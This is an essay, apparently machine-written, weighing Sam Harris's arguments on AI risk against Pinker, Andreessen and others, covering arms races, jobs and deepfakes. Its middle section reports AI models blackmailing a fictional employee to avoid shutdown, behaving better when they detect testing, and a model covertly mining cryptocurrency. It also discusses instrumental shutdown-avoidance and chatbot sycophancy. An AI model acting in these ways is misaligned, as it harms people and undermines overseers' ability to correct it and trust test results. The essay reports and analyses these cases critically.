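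### Whether intelligence brings a will to power

In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Steven Pinker says that fears of a takeover rest on "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power". He says that the two traits "just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". Natural selection gave some primates a desire for dominance, but engineers don't need to build one into a machine. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* makes the same argument. Pinker adds that a machine that turned people into paperclips because making them was its only goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would put it in charge of anything.

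Pinker took up the subject again this autumn after Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In November, Pinker (2026) began *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment".

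That ending may be far-fetched, but it doesn't depend on the AI seeking to dominate anyone. Its goal is the land, like that of the builders who destroy the ants. Harris had also said in 2016 that he did not expect machines to become "spontaneously malevolent", so Pinker's objection doesn't apply to the main version of Harris's argument.

The usual reply to Pinker is that a machine with no lust for power could still seek power as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it achieve almost any other goal. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Harris raised this possibility in 2015, when he asked what a superintelligence might do to ensure "its continued survival or access to computational resources".

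His more recent wording is easier to attack. "Given what intelligence is, you should expect things like deception and manipulation," he said on Making Sense in April 2026, along with instrumental goals that nobody can foresee. But intelligence alone gives no reason to expect these things. Lying or staying switched on would not help a program that answers one geometry question and stops. Deception becomes useful when a system pursues an aim over time and people might get in its way. AI companies are now building agents that do pursue aims over time, so Harris's conclusion may still be right in practice, though partly because of what those companies choose to build.

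The idea of instrumental goals is also vague. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, calls its definition perhaps too murky to have produced any meaningful predictions. Arepo disclaims expertise, but the complaint seems partly justified. The coffee robot has a reason to avoid the off switch, but its training may have given it a much stronger reason to let people use the switch, and the argument doesn't establish which reason it will act on.

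Alexander (2026) begins his reply to Pinker, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by asking whether it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that models will at some point surpass people. He also points out that the models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. This pattern doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, but it makes Pinker's point less comforting. Even if intelligence doesn't bring ambition, it does bring many abilities, so a model could become good at manipulating people without anyone having set out to teach it.

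### How far Harris follows Yudkowsky and Soares

Harris has discussed these questions on his podcast with Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the most pessimistic people in the field. He spoke to Yudkowsky in 2018. In September 2025 he talked to both of them in *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025) about alignment, deception in LLMs and the possibility that AI might develop survival instincts.

In the TED talk, Harris comes close to his guests' view that a superintelligence would necessarily end humanity. He finds it very difficult to see how progress in AI won't destroy people "or inspire us to destroy ourselves". The second possibility makes his claim broader than theirs, since it includes people killing one another over a machine that works as intended. In April 2026 he told Making Sense listeners that he shared the "very worried/doomer case" only "to some degree". He also discussed what would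 happen if a superintelligence turned out to be "sufficiently aligned" with its developer's interests, so he evidently thinks this is possible. He largely shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of why alignment is hard, but he is not certain, as they are, that it will fail.

### Blackmail in the laboratory

Sam Harris can now cite the behavior of existing AI models. In the April episode, Tristan Harris described an experiment in which Anthropic gave an AI model access to a fictional company's emails. The model read that the company was going to shut it down and replace it, found compromising emails about an employee, and used them for blackmail. Tristan Harris said that the leading models from other companies all did the same "between 79 and 96% of the time".

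Anthropic's own paper, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), reports more varied results. It covers 16 models, and the figures Tristan Harris quoted come from five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 did so in only 9%, in a version of the test adapted for it.

Tristan Harris said that people at the White House tend to dismiss the result because the researchers coaxed the model into it. This objection has some merit, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail anyone. But nobody told the models to use blackmail, and they did it after working out for themselves that it would help.

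Pinker could reply that the models learned to write from human text, which contains many stories about blackmailers and rogue computers, and that they may have been imitating those stories. The harm to a victim would be the same either way, but the cause of the behavior matters for predicting what later models will do, because developers may find it easier to train away a bad habit than a strategy that serves a model's goals.

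Anthropic trained a later model to blackmail much less, according to Tristan Harris, but models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested, and they change their behaviour accordingly. "That strikes me as genuinely sinister," Sam Harris said. Lynch and colleagues had already found a hint of this in Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed in 55% of the trials where it stated that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This difference weakens the objection that the scenario was contrived, since the model behaved worse when it seemed to treat the scenario as real, and it makes good results on later tests harder to trust.

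Tristan Harris's other example came from a model's training rather than a staged test. He said the security team at the Chinese company Alibaba noticed a burst of unexplained network activity and traced it to the model, which had opened a hidden connection to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency. He took this as a clear case of a machine acquiring resources because resources help with any goal. That is one explanation, but models try many things in training, and this one may have started mining by chance, without any further purpose.

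Sam Harris says none of this should have come as a surprise. He can fairly claim to have foreseen part of it, because he asked about survival and computing resources in 2015. But neither the essay nor the TED talk mentions deception.

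## The arms race, lost work and misinformation

Harris thinks AI could do enormous damage even if the machines always obeyed. In the 2015 essay, he imagines a superhuman AGI that behaves exactly as its makers intended, and still concludes that "chaos seems a probable outcome". Rival governments might fight over such a machine, and its owners could grow extremely rich while everyone else lost their jobs. He later added misinformation to these concerns. A reader could accept this part of his case while rejecting everything he says about controlling a superintelligence.

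Harris now sees an advantage in warning about harms that even an aligned AI could cause. On Making Sense in April 2026, he said that alignment still sounds like science fiction to most people, who can dismiss the worry as a kind of religious cult. He asked listeners to suppose that God had handed them a perfectly aligned superintelligence. They would still face mass unemployment and political instability, he argued, and anyone who could use the machine to cure cancer could also use it to make a virus.

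### Six months ahead

In the TED talk, Harris calls the race to build superintelligence "a winner-take-all scenario". He says a six-month lead would amount to at least 500,000 years, because he assumes machines would work a million times faster than people. In April 2026 he suggested that a two-month lead, or about 167,000 years by the same calculation, might be enough to "win the world", but only if superintelligence arrived in a single jump.

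Even if a machine did that much thinking, its owners would have to turn the results into power before anyone caught up. A machine might design a missile in a second, but if the factory takes two years to build, a six-month lead produces no missiles. The owners would also have to keep the results secret, because a rival could steal a computer file much faster than it could reproduce the research behind it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. Harris's claim is most plausible for cyberattacks, because an attacker can copy and send software almost immediately.

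A government that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. Harris wrote in 2015 that "mere rumors" of an AGI might make people go berserk. In December 2025 he asked Making Sense listeners to imagine that China had a perfectly obedient superintelligence and had proved it. He put the chances that the United States would bomb China at "50-50". That is a guess, and probably too high, since China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

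The same fear can keep both sides racing when neither wants to. Suppose that two countries racing at full speed face a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each considers losing as bad as catastrophe. If its rival is racing, a country that holds back is sure to lose. If it races too, it faces the 20% risk and a 40% chance of losing if the two are evenly matched, so racing is the better choice. But if the rival holds back, racing alone might carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and holding back as well only 2%. Each country would then do best to hold back, provided it could trust the other to do the same.

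Tristan Harris doubts that the people in charge see the stakes this way. He told Sam Harris that a company head who thinks the end is inevitable might prefer one with "your logo on it", and Sam Harris agreed. If that is true of even one leading developer, governments will have to restrain their own companies as well as trust each other.

### Looking for a brake

Harris admitted in 2016 that he had no solution, but he suggested "something like a Manhattan Project" on AI. He wanted researchers to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to align the machines, not how to build them, which he thought would happen anyway. The name conveys the urgency and the money he had in mind, but it was an odd choice, because the original Manhattan Project was itself an attempt to beat Germany to a weapon, and the nuclear arms race followed.

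He went further in August 2023, in an interview with Steven Bartlett that appears in The Singju Post's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!* Bartlett asked him about an imaginary button that would halt AI development, and Harris said he would "definitely" pause it until people understood alignment. When Bartlett made the pause permanent, Harris hesitated because aligned AI could do so much good, but said he would still press the button. He thought human researchers would eventually cure cancer without AI if a cure was possible. This was a change from 2015, when he found the prospect of never building an AGI nearly as frightening as building one.

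He did not think anyone had such a button. He said in the TED talk, and again to Bartlett, that there was "no brake to pull". By the end of 2025 he wanted an American president who could unite the world's democracies, so that they could threaten to take their supply chains out of China and plunge it "back into poverty". He also wanted to offer China cooperation on global problems. He blamed Donald Trump more than anyone else for making an alliance of democracies impossible.

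Such a threat might make racing more expensive for China, but it would not assure China that the United States was also holding back. A country that fears its rivals will ruin its economy also has one more reason to want a decisive technology of its own.

In a conversation with Tristan Harris in April 2026, Sam Harris made the case for racing about as strongly as its supporters do. If an authoritarian government might get superintelligence first, he said, "we just cannot lose to China", and he asked how anyone could be slow and careful under those conditions. Tristan Harris asked what the chances were that the winner could control what it had built. Sam Harris then asked "What exactly did we win?", recalling his guest's argument that the United States had won the race to build social media.

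The comparison with social media shows that a country can be first with a technology and still govern it badly, but it is weaker than it looks. Those who want to beat China are mostly thinking of weapons and cyberattacks, and coming second in social media never left a country defenceless. Americans might also have suffered much the same harm if the companies had been Chinese, as TikTok's popularity suggests.

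Harris then said that a "Chernobyl-scale event might be the best-case scenario at this point", because it might bring American and Chinese leaders to the table "with ashen faces". There is some precedent, since governments agreed within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident to warn one another of nuclear accidents. But Harris had also told Bartlett that Covid could have brought Americans together and had instead "fragmented us as a society". A disaster seems to help only when people agree about what caused it, and they might not agree about the cause of an AI disaster, especially if each government suspected the other.

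Some people inside the industry also want limits on AI development. Sam Harris noted in the same Making Sense episode that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been asking for regulation for years, but wasn't sure Altman was being honest. Tristan Harris had heard that 20% of the staff at Anthropic would choose to immediately stop building more powerful models. That figure is hearsay, and even if it is right, it doesn't show what the other 80% think. Tristan Harris had also gone to Washington with requests for guardrails from people in the laboratories, and officials told him they could not act until the public demanded it.

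So even some of the people building AI are willing to consider slowing its development. But the law has only been requested, and Sam Harris's view of the race suggests why one country might be reluctant to pass it alone. If a law made companies wait two months before using a much stronger model to help build the next, the wait would be as long as the lead he thinks could be decisive. Anyone who agrees with him about that lead will want China to wait as well.

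### Jobs "canceled for all time"

Harris's argument about work starts from a machine that could design other machines to do any physical job. Those machines would run on sunlight and cost little more than their raw materials. The machine that designed them could also do most intellectual work. In 2016 Harris said that, unless people immediately shared the new wealth, "a few trillionaires" could appear on the covers of business magazines while everyone else was "free to starve".

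Harris rejected the usual objection that AI will create new jobs as it destroys old ones, as earlier technology did. Most people used to farm, and when tractors replaced them, their descendants became clerks, nurses and programmers. Harris told Bartlett that such comparisons are "fundamentally flawed" because a general intelligence, unlike a tractor, can do the new jobs too. He expected AI to replace highly paid thinkers well before electricians and plumbers. In April 2026 he said the lost jobs would be "canceled for all time", and compared them to being the best chess player in the room, now that a machine always plays better.

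Harris was right to say in 2015 that no law of economics guarantees everyone a job, at least if a job means one that pays enough to live on. Economists have a better objection to his claim than the tractor example. Even if machines are better than people at everything, their owners will use them for the most valuable work as long as machines are scarce, and people can earn something by doing the rest. But people may earn very little. If a machine can do a clerk's daily work for 50 cents, no employer will pay the clerk much more than that for it. And if machines cost only their raw materials, as Harris supposes, they may not stay scarce for long.

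Harris makes an exception for work that people value because a human did it. Someone once sent him an AI-generated conversation between Alan Watts and Terence McKenna, two dead writers he loves, and he didn't care how good it was. But he would happily take a cure for cancer from a machine that felt nothing. In April he guessed that the exceptions, such as novels, plays and basketball, make up about 1% of employment, and he doubted that even nurses' jobs would be safe in the end.

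That 1% may be too low. If machines made food and houses very cheap, people would have more money left for concerts, lessons and companionship, and jobs of this kind could multiply. Chess is a mildly encouraging example, since people still pay to watch grandmasters even though a chess program on a phone can beat them. But people would still need an income to pay for these services.

In 2023, Harris proposed that survival should no longer depend on work, perhaps through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Bartlett worried that people would lose their sense of purpose. Harris replied that many people work mainly to afford a holiday and would find new ways to be happy on the beach. If the rich refused to share, he expected a few terrible years and then a revolution, with crowds dragging the rich off their private jets.

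His own 2015 essay gives a reason to doubt the revolution. In it, he imagined the poor living in a state of nature "policed by drones". Rulers who rely on machines for both their income and their security have much less to fear from a crowd. In April, Tristan Harris raised the related idea of an "intelligence curse", which comes from an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Governments that live off oil can neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and governments that live off AI might do the same. Sam Harris knew the essay and thought the comparison with oil states was apt. He had also become less hopeful about sharing the wealth. In December 2025 he called the research on basic income "somewhat ambiguous" and said that Americans could not even agree on the policy's ethics.

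So far the losses are much smaller than any of this. In April Tristan Harris cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford, which he said had found a 13% or 16% loss in entry-level work. That is serious for people starting a career, but it leaves most entry-level jobs in place, and the figure doesn't show whether those who missed out found other work. On Making Sense, Vinod Khosla forecast 50% unemployment or underemployment by about 2035. Sam Harris has not offered a figure of his own.

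### Agreeing on facts

When the Future of Life Institute asked Harris in 2020 to name the world's most important problems, he started with people's failure to agree on basic facts, not AI, because that failure "prevents us from doing anything else that requires cooperation". This ranks the problems by the order in which people must solve them, so the first isn't necessarily the most destructive. His main example was Covid. People could watch the disease sweep through Italy a few weeks before it reached New York, yet even some very smart people decided it was more or less a hoax.

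Harris blamed the incentives created by advertising, which rewards journalists for attracting attention, so a sensational story pays better than a careful one. Facebook then amplified such stories and sold political advertisements aimed at the people most likely to fall for them. Harris mentioned AI only in passing, as part of the software that competes for people's attention. He also blamed religion and politics, which divided people long before advertising existed, so a new business model for the media would solve only part of the problem.

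ChatGPT connected this worry with his worry about AI. In March 2023, a few months after its release, he discussed "a possible misinformation apocalypse" with Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, according to the description of Making Sense's *The Trouble with AI* (2023). That July, in Making Sense's *AI & Information Integrity* (2023), he and Nina Schick, who advises companies and governments on AI, discussed the choice between detecting fakes and authenticating real recordings. Detection means looking for signs of fakery, which gets harder as fakes improve. To authenticate a recording, its maker attaches a digital signature showing where it came from. This works however good fakes become, but only if people check the signature.

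That August, Harris told Bartlett he was worried about "two species of problem": what people would do with increasingly powerful AI in the near term and whether a later AGI would be aligned. "I was just concerned about the AGI risk," he said of his earlier position, but since Trump and Covid he had also feared "losing a lot that matters" to much simpler tools. He was still worried about alignment in April 2026, when he said he could not take his eyes off the problem because it was the largest and scariest.

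In 2023, Harris imagined a teenager ordering a thousand fake journal articles claiming that mRNA vaccines cause cancer, in the style of *Nature* or *The Lancet*, and getting them in five minutes. He thought a tool that could produce a convincing 45-minute documentary denying the Holocaust might be 18 months or three years away. People might then have to "declare bankruptcy with respect to the internet" and assume that anything lurid was fake until somebody proved otherwise. He thought a fake video of Vladimir Putin announcing a missile launch would be especially dangerous, because leaders might have only half an hour to decide whether to believe it.

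He also feared that Americans would soon be unable to hold an election that most of them accepted as valid. That did not happen in 2024, when the losing candidate conceded the next day, though this doesn't show that fakes are harmless. The dispute over the 2020 election arose without AI, which suggests that losers' willingness to accept defeat matters more than the quality of the fakes.

### The debate with Marc Andreessen

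Harris's most direct opponent that year was Marc Andreessen, who created the first widely used web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen had just published a 7,000-word essay, which Shin (2023) described as a vision of shared wealth and "super productivity". The firm's summary, in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), adds that open markets, not regulation, should shape AI. The two men spoke on 28 June in Making Sense's *Debating the Future of AI* (2023).

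Harris and Andreessen both thought that intelligence is the main source of human progress and that nobody was likely to stop people from pursuing it. According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, a machine-written summary of the episode, Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argued that AI lacks the drive to survive that evolution gave animals, because it is mathematics and code that people build and control. He preferred to look at existing LLMs, which could already discuss moral questions with some sophistication. He also worried about large companies using public fear to protect themselves from competition, and about losing to China.

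The point about drives is much like Steven Pinker's, and the same reply about instrumental goals applies. Andreessen's warning about large companies is harder to answer, because rules that are expensive to follow can keep out small competitors even if the danger is real.

Andreessen also argued that people could unplug a hostile machine. Harris told Bartlett that when he pressed him on this, Andreessen said "you can turn off the internet". Harris could hardly believe he was serious. North Korea could do it, Harris said, but elsewhere the consequences would be unimaginable once hospitals, aircraft and missile systems all depended on AI. The option offers little protection if those consequences would stop people from using it. Andreessen could reply that a shutdown would be tolerable early on, so the real disagreement is about whether people would notice the danger in time.

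Harris admitted he was surprised that companies connected their models to the internet and to millions of customers almost from the start. He and others who worried about safety had assumed that laboratories would keep a powerful new system "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet, and then agonise over whether to let it out. His 2015 image of ten young men wondering whether to flip a switch depends on there being such a decision.

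Andreessen stands to gain from the optimistic view. TIME noted that his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 alone. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong. Andreessen now advises the American president on science and technology. The topics announced for CSIS's June interview *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) included who will bear the burden of AI and whether institutions can absorb the disruption, which Harris has been asking about since 2015.

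### Deepfakes and flattering chatbots

By April 2026 Harris had experienced the problem he had predicted. During the war with Iran, he saw a video of missiles falling after the announcement of a ceasefire and realised he could not tell whether it was real. He stopped watching and waited for a news organisation to check it. He said the worst effect of deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, may be that people "start to think that nothing is true".

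He loses interest in a spectacular nature film once he knows it is AI-generated, and he had some hope that other people might react the same way and drift away from social media and back to trustworthy newspapers. Tristan Harris was less sure, having recently spent several minutes on a 1950s version of *Star Wars* that he knew was AI-generated. Sam Harris's hope also depends on people trusting the newspapers, and he had told Bartlett that about half of American society had no trust in its institutions at all. His remedy for fakes therefore depends on solving the problem he ranked first in 2020.

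Chatbots can mislead people even when nobody intends it. Harris said in April that their "sycophantic behavior", their habit of agreeing with and praising users, was sending some people into a messiah complex or another form of madness. Tristan Harris had been getting about five emails a week from people who believed they had solved quantum physics or climate change with a chatbot's help. Such stories show that this happens, but not how often, or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

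Plain mistakes are less dramatic, but they add up. If a chatbot got one answer in ten wrong and its errors were independent, someone who asked it five questions would have a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Harris had marvelled in April at how quickly a chatbot can list the causes of climate change, and said it was like being in the presence of "narrow superintelligence already", but a chatbot can give wrong answers just as quickly.
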